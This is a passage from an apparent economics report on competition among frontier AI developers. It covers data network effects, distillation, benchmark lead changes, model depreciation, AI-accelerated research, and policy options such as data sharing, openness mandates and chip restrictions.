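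Brcic cites Metcalfe's law to support the faster growth. This rule of thumb holds that the value of a network rises with the square of its number of users. It is based on the number of possible connections between people, and it isn't obvious that a person's memories combine in the same way. An assistant might learn most of what it needs in the first few weeks.

As in Hagiu and Wright's model, how much a user loses by leaving depends on how much the assistant's memory helps and how quickly a new assistant could learn the same things. If the new assistant could read an exported copy of that memory, the user might lose almost nothing.

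Brcic's argument is conceptual, but he proposes measuring how much productivity people lose when they switch products, how long they take to recover it, and whether a product's memory of them makes them less likely to leave. Allcott and colleagues estimate that switching search engines costs users less than one cent per two weeks. Estimates from search are a poor substitute for the measurements Brcic proposes, because people who switch search engines don't have to give the new one much information about themselves.

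Personal memory could also strengthen learning across users if it helps a developer interpret each user's feedback, as search histories seem to have done at Yahoo. That would depend on whether the developer trains on remembered conversations or uses them only for the person who had them.

### Data that don't come from users

A follower with few users can try to get training data elsewhere. It can use synthetic data, which a computer generates to imitate or replace real-world data. Cofone, Strandburg and Tilmes (2026) argue in *Taxonomizing Synthetic Data for Law* that the value of synthetic data depends mainly on how well its makers understand what the data represent.

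Organizations can make synthetic data in three ways. A hospital might slightly alter its patients' ages to protect their privacy, which makes the data less accurate. A developer might add artificial examples to a small dataset, which helps only if its assumptions about the missing cases are right. A developer might also simulate data from known rules, such as those of a game or a physical system, which requires almost no real examples.

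Simulation helps newcomers most in domains such as chess, where the rules are the same for everybody. It is much less useful for predicting what people want, which is what a leader learns from its users. If a newcomer has data from 100 customers and generates a million artificial ones, the artificial customers will mostly repeat whatever was unusual about the original 100. The leader can use the same technique, and its larger dataset gives it a better starting point. Cofone and colleagues therefore doubt that synthetic data will weaken the advantage of established firms, as the legal scholars Gal and Lynskey expect.

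A developer with few users can also train its model on tasks whose answers a computer can check. It can have the model attempt a mathematical problem thousands of times and reward the attempts that reach the right answer, without involving customers. The same method works for code that has to pass a test. Dong, Liang and colleagues credit this training with large improvements in the reasoning of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. But they expect it to work less well for open-ended tasks, where a program can't easily check whether the result is what the user wanted.

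A developer can also pay experts to write or correct answers. If each correction like those in the Tencent dataset cost $5, 50,000 of them would cost $250,000, which is very little for a large AI company. Work that takes an expert a day could cost much more, and experts hired to invent tasks may miss the odd problems that real users bring. A follower can also train on a rival's outputs.

*From Data Myths to Data Reality*, from the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), argues more broadly that developers can do without large stores of users' data. ICLE points to models that do well with small, carefully selected datasets, and to OpenAI's early success against Google and Meta, which had far more data. That success suggests that data from search and social media gave their owners little protection in the chatbot market. It doesn't show that chatbot data won't protect a chatbot company,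 because OpenAI has since become the firm with the users.

Most of these substitutes for users' data cost money, either to pay experts or to buy the computing power to generate and check answers. They shift some of the advantage from companies with many users to companies with money to spend. A follower may be able to replace the data it lacks if it has rich investors, but perhaps not if it depends on its own small revenue.

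### Fitting the measurements to the models

The theoretical models need different measurements, and the studies supply only some of them.

| Quantity in the models | Evidence from these studies | What they don't estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Hagiu and Wright's learning function f(N) | Roughly logarithmic at Bing; still rising at 200,000 examples in Tencent's Python test | What further improvements are worth to customers |
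| Prüfer and Schottmüller's α, the extra cost of innovating with fewer users | Indirect, since data improve search results | How much users' data reduce the cost of research |
| How strongly users respond to quality | A small, imprecise effect in search | The response of people who use AI systems |
| The value of within-user learning | Faster learning at Yahoo when users had longer histories | The cost of leaving an assistant with a long memory |
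| Choi and colleagues' k, the market share that an early entrant keeps | None | How much of that share comes from data |
| RAND's β, the effect of a deployment lead on technology | A loose comparison with search | The value for AI that can do any human job |

The lack of an estimate for α matters because Prüfer and Schottmüller's tipping result depends on it. Klein's experiment kept the algorithm fixed, so it measured the effect of data on a finished product. To estimate α, researchers would need to know how much two firms with different amounts of data spent to achieve the same improvement. The cost of substitutes could provide an upper limit, since a follower wouldn't pay more to work around its lack of users than equivalent data would cost.

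Bing's learning curve gives a rough sense of scale for β. The curve fitted by Allcott and colleagues implies that 10 percent more data would raise Bing's click rate from 23.5 to just under 23.6 percent, an improvement of about 0.35 percent. In RAND's "stable gap" case, a leader that always ran 10 percent more AI than its rival would end up with about 14 percent better technology, and in the "development flywheel" case the advantage would be larger. The data feedback in both cases is many times stronger than in Bing, the product where researchers have measured it best, although click rates are a crude measure of technology and an AI that did everyone's work would have more to learn from than clicks.

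## What the AI market shows about leads, catching up and spending

A developer can stay ahead through users' data, money, talent or AI that helps with research. People in the industry have argued since 2023 about whether any of these gives a lasting advantage, and some of their predictions can now be checked against release dates, benchmark scores and sales records.

### Two predictions from 2023

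In 2023, Anthropic was a two-year-old company trying to raise $300 million at a valuation of $4.1 billion. In a pitch to investors that TechCrunch obtained, it predicted that AI models would begin to automate large parts of the economy, and that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles" (AIwire, 2023). Anthropic had an incentive to make this prediction because it was asking investors for money to train one of those models.

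In May of that year, the newsletter SemiAnalysis published a leaked memo by a Google researcher, titled *We Have No Moat, and Neither Does OpenAI*. In business, a moat is an advantage that keeps competitors out. The researcher argued that outside developers were catching up with Google and OpenAI because they could adapt openly available models quickly and cheaply and build on each other's results.

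Anthropic's recent funding supports arguments both for lasting leads and for catching up. *Anthropic vaults to a $965 billion valuation with new funding* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that Anthropic raised $65 billion in May 2026 and passed OpenAI in valuation. The cost of staying in the race is one argument for a lasting lead, since few newcomers could raise as much. But Anthropic was much smaller than OpenAI in 2023, so its rise also shows that investors will pay for a follower to catch up.

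Williams (2026) argues in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* that the American strategy of building the most advanced models could be losing ground to cheaper open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. If such a model is good enough for most work, its developer can win customers without taking the lead.

### Catching up by copying

The best-known case of catching up is R1, an open-weight model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, puts it 130 days behind closed models, which customers can use only through a developer's service. By that estimate, R1 was level with the closed models of September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence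 Capital*, report that DeepSeek charged roughly a tenth of its competitors' prices.

A follower can progress faster through distillation, which means training its model on a stronger model's answers to a large number of questions. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek did this with its own model, R1. The company trained smaller models from Alibaba and Meta on about 800,000 examples, most of them produced with R1, which gave the smaller models much of R1's skill at mathematics and programming.

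After R1's release, OpenAI said it had seen signs that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. The accusation came from a competitor, and even if true, distillation could explain only part of R1's success, because OpenAI hid its models' full reasoning from users. DeepSeek also trained R1 on problems whose answers a computer could check.

Distillation works best for a follower that is well behind, since there is less to learn from a model only slightly better than its own. The leader can also block accounts it suspects of copying. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, lists a crackdown on distillation and export controls on chips among the pressures that could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind. If the gap widens, it will be hard to tell how much of their earlier progress came from copying, because both restrictions apply at once.

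### How often the best model has changed hands

Epoch AI, a research organisation, publishes the scores behind its Epoch Capabilities Index. They show how the lead moved between December 2024 and April 2026:

| Release | Model | Developer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | o1 | OpenAI | 142.7 |
| March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 144.6 |
| April 2025 | o3 | OpenAI | 147.1 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | OpenAI | 150.0 |
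| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 153.5 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | 153.7 |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 156.6 |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 157.7 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 159.4 |

The lead changed hands at least six times in the year to March 2026. Some of these changes may be noise, because a model's score is uncertain by several points and GPT-5.2 beat Gemini 3 Pro by only 0.2. Raschka reports that by December 2026 a third company, Anthropic, was in front, with Claude Fable 5.2 scoring highest on the Progress Index of Artificial Analysis, which tests AI models.

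The same few developers keep producing the best AI model, though none has held the lead for long. Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier from 2023 to the end of 2025 came from the United States.

Anthropic's forecast has held up so far if "anyone" meant newcomers, but not if it included the leader's closest rivals, since OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all led. The forecast was also about the cycles that follow the 2026 models, and those have barely begun.

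### How far behind the followers are

Estimates of how far the followers lag vary with the models compared and the method used. Two of the figures below are percentages, one from Stanford University's AI Index, which Caixin Global (2026) reported, and the other from Bloomberg Intelligence, which ChinaTechNews.com (2026) reported in *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*.

| Comparison | Date | Gap |
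|---|---|---|
| Chinese and US models (Epoch AI) | 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Open-weight and closed models (Epoch AI) | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Top Chinese and US models (Stanford) | April 2026 | 2.7% |
| Chinese and US models (Bloomberg Intelligence) | June 2026 | 6% |
| Best Chinese open-weight model and closed models (Raschka) | December 2026 | 93 days |
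| Best US open-weight model and closed models (Raschka) | December 2026 | 177 days |

The percentage gaps mean little because they depend on where the scale starts. On December 3, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337 on the Progress Index, 8 percent below Claude Fable 5.2's 368. If Artificial Analysis subtracted 300 from every score, the gap would grow to 46 percent, though the models' abilities would be the same.

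A lag in months is easier to interpret, but it also depends on which earlier model we use for comparison. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that new models arrive in jumps, so a follower rarely has exactly the same score as an earlier leader. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on Epoch's index in April 2026. Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, scored 153.5, and GPT-5, released more than eight months earlier, scored 150. The lag is therefore five months if we look for the first model that was better, and more than eight if we look for one that was about as good. A smooth trend line, which scaling01 prefers, would avoid this choice.

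The lag also grows between releases. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on November 4, and 93 days behind a month later because the model had not changed. Developers may also reach a score privately long before they sell a model that achieves it, so all of these figures could understate the leaders' advantage.

Zhang and colleagues compared the best open-weight model with the frontier using their own scale. Between early 2024 and May 2026, the gap fell from 0.76 to 0.39 standard deviations. The frontier advanced about 1 standard deviation a year, so open-weight models went from roughly nine months behind to between four and five, which is close to Epoch's estimate.

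Followers have therefore moved closer to the leader without overtaking it. This resembles Gan's diffusion model, in which a follower that learns from the leader can settle at a steady distance behind it.

### How quickly a model loses its value

A trained model doesn't wear out, but customers stop paying for it when a better one is released. Zhang and colleagues measured this with weekly records from OpenRouter, a marketplace that resells access to models from almost every major developer. OpenRouter customers can switch models by changing one line of text.

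Frontier versions are models that ranked in the top tenth for capability when they entered the market. The typical one lost half its share of the marketplace's revenue within 12 weeks of its launch period. The central estimate of the decline is 3.2 log points (units of the natural logarithm) a year, which would leave a version with about 4 percent of its original share after a year.

When a model version lost share, newer versions from rivals took about four fifths of it and the developer's own newer versions took between a tenth and a third. Price cuts on older models accounted for almost none of it. How fast a version lost share depended on the task. Its share of programming halved in nine weeks and its share of role-play in seven months, while its share of translation didn't fall at all.

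A version's market share falls, but the market is growing very fast. OpenRouter's revenue grew about twelvefold during a typical version's first year, so a version with a twentieth of its earlier share could still earn more than half as much as before. If the market had grown only as fast as the largest developers' total revenue, a version's income would have fallen by 67 to 78 percent.

A simple formula explains most of the decline. A version loses share at a rate of

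θ(1 − s)g,

where θ is how strongly customers respond to capability, s is the version's share and g is how fast its rivals improve. Zhang and colleagues estimate that θ is 2.74, which means that a version one standard deviation better than another gets about 15 times as many customers, other things equal. With g at 1.03 standard deviations a year and s at about 2 percent, the formula gives a loss of 2.8 log points a year, compared with 2.6 in their direct measurement.

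The same formula implies that a leading developer with 27 percent of the market would lose share at about 2.1 log points a year if it stopped releasing models, leaving it with about an eighth of its original share after 12 months. In Prüfer and Schottmüller's model, by contrast, the leader can stop innovating and keep its customers.

### Why the same developers stay ahead

Zhang and colleagues distinguish between a model version, which quickly loses its value, and the capability that a developer carries into its next versions. This capability includes the developer's data, training methods, computing infrastructure and partly trained models.

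To measure how long a lead lasts, Zhang and colleagues looked at 47 occasions when a new release improved a developer's position relative to the five leading developers. On average, the release put the developer 0.51 standard deviations further ahead, of which 0.33 remained after six months and 0.20 after a year. They conclude that the lead shrinks by 0.5 to 0.7 log points a year. At that rate it takes 12 to 17 months to halve, compared with about 11 weeks for the revenue share of a single version.

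These figures are much less certain than the one for versions. The range for one estimate includes no decline, and the range for another includes a decline twice as fast as the central figure. Some apparent leads may also have come from lucky test scores, and those leads would fade even if rivals did nothing.

Anthropic's sales illustrate both rates. Its Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned more than 80 percent of OpenRouter's paid revenue in early 2025, then lost three quarters of that share within four weeks after Anthropic released its next model. Because Anthropic kept replacing its models, it still had the highest revenue of any developer in 106 of 116 weeks.

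OpenAI and Google led Epoch's index for most of this time, so the developer with the highest benchmark score usually didn't have the highest sales. About half of the use that OpenRouter classifies is programming, and a general index may not measure what programmers want from a model.

OpenRouter's customers also have little loyalty to a particular developer. In a sample of 277 applications, a new frontier model typically became one of an application's ten most-used models within a week of reaching the marketplace. Customers commonly use several suppliers, and a developer's older versions lose only somewhat more business to its own new version than to a rival's.

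But OpenRouter attracts customers who want to be able to switch. It doesn't include ordinary ChatGPT users or most large companies with negotiated contracts, and habit or an assistant's memory could keep those customers longer. The data also don't show how much of a developer's lasting capability comes from its users, so they neither confirm nor rule out a data network effect.

### Why the race may involve too little investment

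Zhang and colleagues find that competition makes developers invest too little, whereas many race models conclude that it makes them spend too much on speed. Zhang and colleagues compare two effects of an improvement that a developer ignores when it sets its budget: the profit that rivals lose, and the benefit to customers that the developer can't charge for.

The calculation assumes three equal developers with 27 percent of the market each, and a mix of free, small and open models with the other 19 percent. When one developer improves its model, it draws customers from all the alternatives in proportion to their market shares. The two rivals have 54 of the remaining 73 percent, so 74 percent of the customers it gains come from them.

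Suppose the new customers bring the developer 100 in profit. In the economic model, customers gain another 100 that they don't pay for and rivals lose 74, so the benefit the developer ignores is larger than the harm. Existing customers also buy more when the AI model improves, which the developer does take into account. Including this, an improvement is worth 17 percent more to society than to the developer that pays for it.

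The result assumes that rivals don't change their plans. Zhang and colleagues also simulated two developers that respond to each other's releases, and again found fewer releases than would be best for society. However, the simulation has a stable solution only at some release costs.

More importantly, their calculation leaves out the risk of catastrophe. In Gan's model, three labs do too much capability research because each lab endangers the others. Both results can be right, since a market may undersupply useful products and still move too fast for safety.

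### Competing on a leaderboard

Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, study when AI models could become interchangeable because developers copy each other and aim for the same test scores. On a leaderboard such as LM Arena, people compare answers from two models and choose the better one. In the paper's theory, each developer divides its spending among several skills to maximise the share of these comparisons it wins, minus the cost.

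In one example, there are two skills, say programming and mathematics, and each counts for half of the comparisons. One developer gets four times as much from a given investment in programming as from the same investment in mathematics, and the reverse is true for its rival. In equilibrium, each spends only on its own speciality and wins two thirds of the comparisons there. Another unit of spending on the weaker skill would cost twice what it gained. The two developers have the same overall win rate, but their models are good at different skills.

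If both developers were equally good at both skills, they could make identical models in equilibrium. Even then, a developer that had fallen behind in one skill could gain more by working on it, because returns diminish. In the example's formula, raising spending on a skill from 1 to 2 units improves the score by 0.41, while going from 3 to 4 improves it by 0.22.

Using data from LM Arena and OpenRouter, Raman and colleagues found that developers improved most in the categories where they lagged, but kept some of their particular strengths. Over time, more models came close to the top, and customers spread their use across more developers.

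This could mean that developers respond to rivals by working on their weaknesses, but there are other explanations. A weak skill is cheaper to improve than a strong one, whether or not a rival is ahead. And a developer that scored badly in one category through bad luck will probably do better next time even if its spending stays the same.

### Do developers spend more because of their rivals?

The four largest American cloud companies planned to spend about $325 billion on capital projects in 2025, according to Zhang and colleagues, and forecasts for 2026 exceed $500 billion. The 2025 figure dates from February, after R1 had suggested that a good model might need less computing power, so the companies evidently still thought they needed their data centres.

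All four may have been responding to each other, or they may have reached the same conclusion about the technology. If one landowner strikes oil, the neighbours start drilling, partly to reach a shared reservoir first and partly because they have learned that there is oil. Rivals similarly learn from a new AI model both that they have fallen behind and that a better model is possible.

Spending by OpenAI and Anthropic doesn't show which of the two explanations is right either. In 2025, OpenAI spent $8.3 billion on computing for research and development, about 2.1 times as much as the year before. Anthropic spent $4.1 billion, about 2.7 times as much. The smaller company was clearly not discouraged, but its revenue was also growing faster, by a factor of about 4.5 a year compared with 3 for OpenAI. On a logarithmic scale, research spending at both companies grew about two thirds as fast as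 revenue. A fixed reinvestment rule would produce the same pattern even if neither company responded to the other, and two companies are too few to tell whether they did.

The simulations by Zhang and colleagues predict a discouragement effect. When two firms could choose their investment continuously, a firm 0.3 standard deviations behind invested almost nothing, while a firm equally far ahead kept pace with the frontier. Real developers that far behind have kept spending, perhaps because investors pay for more than one model at a time, or because developers expect a single good release to put them back in the lead.

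Developers can also respond without increasing their budgets, by moving computing power from customers to research. In 2025, OpenAI spent $8 billion on computing to serve users, $4.5 billion of it for paying users. About 72 percent of its total computing spending went to research or free use. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, calculates from one frontier lab's 2026 accounts that at least 73 percent went to something other than paying customers. He also quotes Anthropic's description of its computing power as "a single, fungible pool" that it can direct to research, customers or internal use.

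A company with such a pool could respond to a rival within days by reallocating computing power, while building a new data centre takes years. Annual accounts would not show the change, so researchers would need to know how each developer divided its computing power in the weeks before and after a rival's release.

The timing of releases gives a clearer sign of rivalry. Zhang and colleagues counted 30 frontier versions released over about 116 weeks. Anthropic released 8 of them, typically one week after a rival's release. If the other 22 had arrived at random times, the typical gap would have been between three and four weeks. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on February 5, 2026, the same day OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex. Training takes much longer than a week, so this suggests that developers consider their rivals when deciding when to release a finished model. It doesn't show that a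 rival made them spend more on training it.

A better test would use an event that weakens one developer without revealing anything about the technology, such as a delay to its new data centre. If its rivals then changed their research budgets, competition would be the likely reason.

### AI that speeds up research

Anthropic's 2023 forecast would become more plausible if the best models helped their developers build even better ones. METR, which evaluates AI models, examined this with access to Anthropic's internal data. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the speedup to AI's help with research.

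Outsiders can't fully check this estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the evidence could speed up other developers. If so, rivals could partly copy the methods behind Anthropic's advantage.

Google DeepMind reported in October that it had seen no significant speed-up in its progress. According to *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, a Decrypt news article, AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's internal measure of capability had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more computing power and investment in its organisation.

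But a month later, in an interview reported by The News International, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, called recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build its successors) a major factor in the company's recent gains. AI's contribution may have grown since October, or Kavukcuoglu may have been describing help that doesn't yet show up as faster overall progress. The October report is the stronger evidence because it refers to measurements.

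The difference in speed between developers matters more to the race than the speed-up itself. Epoch's index has been rising by 14 points a year. If two developers start level and improve at that rate, but one then doubles its speed, the faster one will be 14 points ahead after a year, which is as much as its rival gains in that time.

If every developer doubles its speed, the gaps in capability stay the same but the lags in months halve. A follower that stays 7 points behind goes from six months behind to three. So if the frontier has accelerated, the short lags measured in late 2026 are weaker evidence of catching up than they seem.

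Rivals can also use a leader's released models in their own research, so the leader's exclusive advantage comes from unreleased models and from knowing how to use them well. This limits how far ahead the leader can get, unless it keeps its best models to itself for longer.

A single doubling of speed also doesn't make a lead reinforce itself the way it does in the RAND simulations where the technology gap widens on its own. On November 10, in the filing for its planned share sale, Anthropic said it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

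## How the choice of model changes the policy advice

The market evidence doesn't settle why today's leading developers are ahead or how long they will stay ahead, so governments have to choose policies without knowing which model is right. A policy can look helpful in one model and harmful in another, often because the two models differ in a single assumption.

### Making a leader share its data

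Prüfer and Schottmüller propose that firms in data-driven markets share anonymised user data with their competitors. In their model, the market tips because each improvement costs more for a firm with fewer users. If both firms have data from all users, this cost difference disappears.

In the earlier example, each firm would then add 0.5 to its quality on every turn, at a cost of 12.5 percent of a period's revenue. The firm that moves first would reach 75 percent of the market on its own turns and fall back to 50 percent on its rival's turns.

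The leader still has a reason to innovate after sharing its data, because a better product attracts users. However, two active firms duplicate research spending, so society doesn't always gain. The simulations by Prüfer and Schottmüller suggest that the benefits outweigh this cost when data make research much cheaper.

Hagiu and Wright warn that a firm that expects to receive its rival's data has less reason to compete for customers, which can hurt them. In the earlier example with the flattening learning curve, the incumbent's data add 40 to its product's value, and an entrant whose basic product is better by 10 first sells at 30 below cost.

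If the incumbent must hand over its data next period, the entrant will get the data whether or not it wins customers today, so it stops selling at a loss. The incumbent can then charge 30 above cost for one more period, which leaves customers 30 worse off. In later periods customers get the same value for money with or without the duty to share data, so only the firms gain from it.

If the two basic products are equally good, the same duty helps customers. An entrant without data cannot win, so it offers no discounts that the duty could remove. Once it has the data, it can match the incumbent, and the price falls from 40 above cost to cost.

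The effect on customers therefore depends on whether the follower was about to subsidize them to gain market share. Prüfer and Schottmüller's model can't capture the loss of these subsidies because its products are free. AI developers do pay to attract users. In 2025, for example, OpenAI spent about $3.5 billion on computing for people who used its products without paying.

According to Hagiu and Wright, privacy rules can also protect a leader, even if they apply to everyone. An incumbent that has already learned what it needs loses nothing when learning slows. If a privacy rule halved the speed of learning on the flattening curve, the entrant's basic product would have to be better by 14.4 instead of 9.0.

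### When a small firm wants to share

*The Strategic Value of Data Sharing in Interdependent Markets*, published in *Management Science*, examines voluntary data sharing. A large company with a monopoly in one market, such as search, enters a second market, such as smartwatches, where it competes with a specialist. Data from each market improves the large company's product in the other. The specialist can keep its data or give it to the large company for free.

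Suppose each unit of data from one market raises what customers in the other will pay by 0.2. If both firms kept their spending on quality the same, sharing data would lower the specialist's profit by about 1 percent, because it would strengthen a rival. If they can change their spending, the model's equations imply that sharing raises the specialist's profit by about 12 percent.

If the specialist gives away its data, the large company benefits from the specialist's sales because they supply it with data, so it spends about 11 percent less on improving its own competing product. The specialist spends about 11 percent more on improving its product. An analyst using a model with fixed investment would therefore advise the specialist to keep its data, while one using a model with endogenous investment would advise giving them away.

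Both firms gain, but customers in the specialist's market lose because competition is weaker. The loss is small in this example, where total sales fall by about half a percent. If data are valuable enough, customers in the large company's main market lose as well. This is the reverse of requiring a dominant firm to share data with smaller ones, but it shows that data sharing doesn't always increase competition.

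### What Google has to share

Courts and regulators have already required Google to share data. In *United States v. Google*, a federal judge ruled in 2024 that the company had illegally maintained its monopoly in search. In 2025 the judge ordered it to share parts of its search index and some data on users' behaviour with qualified competitors. The order still allowed Google to pay companies such as Apple to make its search engine the default.

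Both sides have appealed. Google wants the court to overturn the monopoly verdict (MediaPost, *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict*, 2026), while the states that sued want a ban on payments for default status (Law360, *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*). The US Department of Justice and Google asked the court to hear the appeals as soon as December 9 (Law360, *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*). The two sides also disagree about how to carry out the existing order, and Google argues that the enforcers' proposals go beyond it (Law360, *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*).

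The European Union's data-sharing duty comes from the Digital Markets Act, which sets special rules for the largest online platforms. Davison (2026), in *Europe requires Google to share data*, reports that the European Commission issued a binding decision on July 16, 2026. From January 2027, Google must give other search engines anonymised data on what people search for, which results they see and click, and how Google ranks them. Southern (2026), in *Google Must Share Anonymized Search Data With Rivals*, reports that AI chatbots that search the web can also qualify for the data.

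*Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries* (Rijo, 2026) reports that recipients get daily records for five years at prices based on cost. Google had fought for anonymisation that would have removed more than 90 percent of unique queries. That would have removed much of the most useful data, because extra data in the Cliqz experiment improved results for rare queries but not for popular ones. But a rare query can also be easier to trace to a person. *Google Appeals European Commission's DMA Requirement To Share Search History Data* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that Google appealed against the decision in September, saying the decision doesn't anonymise people's search histories sufficiently.

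The European Data Protection Board had commented on a draft of the measures in May. In a letter to the Commission, its chair, Talus (2026), asked for close monitoring of how the measures work in practice. The board also warned that the same methods might not be enough to anonymise data in other cases.

Data sharing can weaken Google's position only if users respond to better results from other search engines. Allcott and colleagues estimate that sharing Google's data with Bing wouldn't raise Bing's market share, which suggests that a ban on default payments might do more than data sharing, at least for a rival that already has plenty of data.

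The European decision lets AI developers receive search data but doesn't require them to share their own users' conversations. It is therefore a limited test of what would happen if the leading chatbot had to share its data.

### Making models open

Governments could instead require developers to publish more about their models, such as the weights or the tools for adapting them. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies how this affects prices and competition. In the paper's setup, a company that builds applications, such as a coding assistant, uses an established developer's model in the first period. In the second period, a new developer offers an equally capable model.

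The builder has to adapt whichever model it uses, and openness makes this cheaper. As people use the application, the builder also learns how the first model behaves, which makes that model cheaper to adapt next time. But published tools and documentation can help it adapt the newcomer's model too. At equal fees, the builder stays with the first developer if

k × Q ≥ η,

where Q is how much people use the application in the first period, η is the first developer's openness, and k is how much the builder learns from each unit of use.

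The first developer chooses how open to be and whether to charge a high or low fee. Xu and colleagues find three strategies. In "Harvest", it charges the high fee, opens its model fully and lets the builder leave later. In "Defend", it keeps the high fee but restricts openness so that the builder stays. In "Dominate", it charges the low fee, which encourages use and gives the builder so much experience that the developer can be fairly open without losing the builder.

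With one of their sets of illustrative values, the builder earns 5 for each unit of use, the fee is 0.5 or 2.5, and openness can be at most 1.5. Their formulas then give these results:

| k | Strategy | Fee | Openness | Use in first period | Change in welfare if full openness is compulsory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Harvest | 2.5 | 1.5 | 3.1 | None |
| 0.21 | Defend | 2.5 | 0.36 | 1.7 | +166% |
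| 0.26 | Dominate | 0.5 | 1.41 | 5.4 | −3% |

Welfare here is the combined gain of both developers, the builder and its users. It falls in the last row because the developer raises its fee to 2.5. Under full openness, the developer has no reason to keep its fee low, because the builder would leave even at a low fee. The builder's experience would be worth 0.26 × 5.6 = 1.46, less than the openness of 1.5.

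First-period use falls from 5.4 to 3.1. In the second period, the builder can adapt the newcomer's model more cheaply than the old one, so use rises from 13.6 to 14.1. This gain is smaller than the first-period loss, a result that Xu and colleagues call the openness trap.

In this example, the trap exists only when k is between about 0.257 and 0.267, the upper limit of the range studied. At 0.25, compulsory openness still raises the fee, but welfare increases by 6 percent. The possible gain is also much larger than the possible loss, so the example is a weak argument against openness.

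The trap disappears if the builder's experience is portable enough, meaning that its work with the first model also helps it adapt the newcomer's. The developer then finds it harder to keep the builder, so a low fee is less worthwhile. With the same values, the trap disappears once the k for the newcomer's model exceeds about 0.005, less than 2 percent of the highest k for the first model. Above about 0.018, the developer never chooses the low-fee strategy.

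A builder probably has enough portable experience to avoid the trap if it writes its tests to work with any model, but it might not if it has spent years adjusting to a single model's quirks. The size of the price rise also depends on the assumption that the developer can choose only between two fees. With more options, it might raise its fee less.

The trap works through public information that helps a rival, so it may not apply to safety reports that only a regulator sees. Xu and colleagues also leave out research on the models themselves, so their results don't show whether openness would speed up an AI race.

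A subsidy for using AI can have a similar effect. With slightly different values, a subsidy of 0.5 per unit can lead the developer to raise its fee from 0.8 to 2.5, so the builder pays 2.0 after the subsidy instead of 0.8. This happens only when k is between about 0.180 and 0.187.

### Restricting the leader

Sytsma tests whether a follower could stop a leader's economic advantage from becoming extreme. He takes the simulation runs in which the leader eventually has 100 times the follower's income and changes the coefficients once the leader's income is five times the follower's. The changes last for the rest of the 20 years.

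One policy, "full-stack denial", limits the leader's access to advanced chips and its ability to build more hardware. The medium version reduces data feedback and the reinvestment of income by a fifth, and lowers λx, the rate at which the technology gap widens by itself, by 0.04. Another policy, "ecosystem containment", limits sales of the leader's AI in other countries, so that improvements in its technology increase deployment by less.

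| Policy | Strength | 100-fold gap avoided, without self-reinforcing technology | 100-fold gap avoided, with self-reinforcing technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | Weak | 30.1% | 3.0% |
| | Medium | 67.5% | 6.2% |
| | Strong | 92.8% | 11.5% |
| Ecosystem containment | Weak | 9.6% | 0.3% |
| | Medium | 14.5% | 0.6% |
| | Strong | 19.3% | 0.8% |

Medium denial is about eleven times as likely to succeed when technology doesn't reinforce itself, meaning that better AI doesn't speed up AI research enough to widen the gap. In that case, the leader depends on the feedback loops through data and hardware, which denial weakens. If technology does reinforce itself, the leader doesn't need those loops to stay ahead.

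These percentages depend on the same assumptions as the original simulations. Only about 80 of the 2,024 runs that reached a 100-fold gap did so without self-reinforcing technology, so chance alone could move the 67.5 percent by about 10 percentage points. Medium denial succeeded in only about 9 percent of all runs, a share that would have been higher if Sytsma had allowed fewer positive values of λx.

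The result for self-reinforcing technology also depends on the assumed strength of the policy. Positive values of λx range up to 0.5, so a cut of 0.04 makes only 8 percent of them negative. A policy that slowed the leader's research much more could have a larger effect.

The lead can also keep growing under a policy that avoids a 100-fold gap within 20 years. In the "development flywheel" case, medium denial cuts the lead's growth rate from about 0.15 to 0.055 a year, so the gap takes about 19 years to grow from fivefold to 100-fold instead of 7. If the gap reached fivefold in year 8, it would reach 100-fold in year 27, and the policy would count as a success because that is after the 20-year cutoff.

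Acting earlier helps, especially against self-reinforcing technology. In that case, strong denial that starts early enough avoids a 100-fold gap about a quarter of the time. Sytsma concludes that timing may matter more than strength. But strength matters a great deal without self-reinforcing technology, where strong denial succeeds three times as often as weak denial at the fivefold gap.

The simulations also leave out what the policy costs and how the leader would retaliate. A follower with a fifth of the leader's income might struggle to enforce it. American export controls on chips to China restrict a follower rather than the leader, so in the same model they would be more likely to widen the gap.

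### Mergers, compute limits and speed rules

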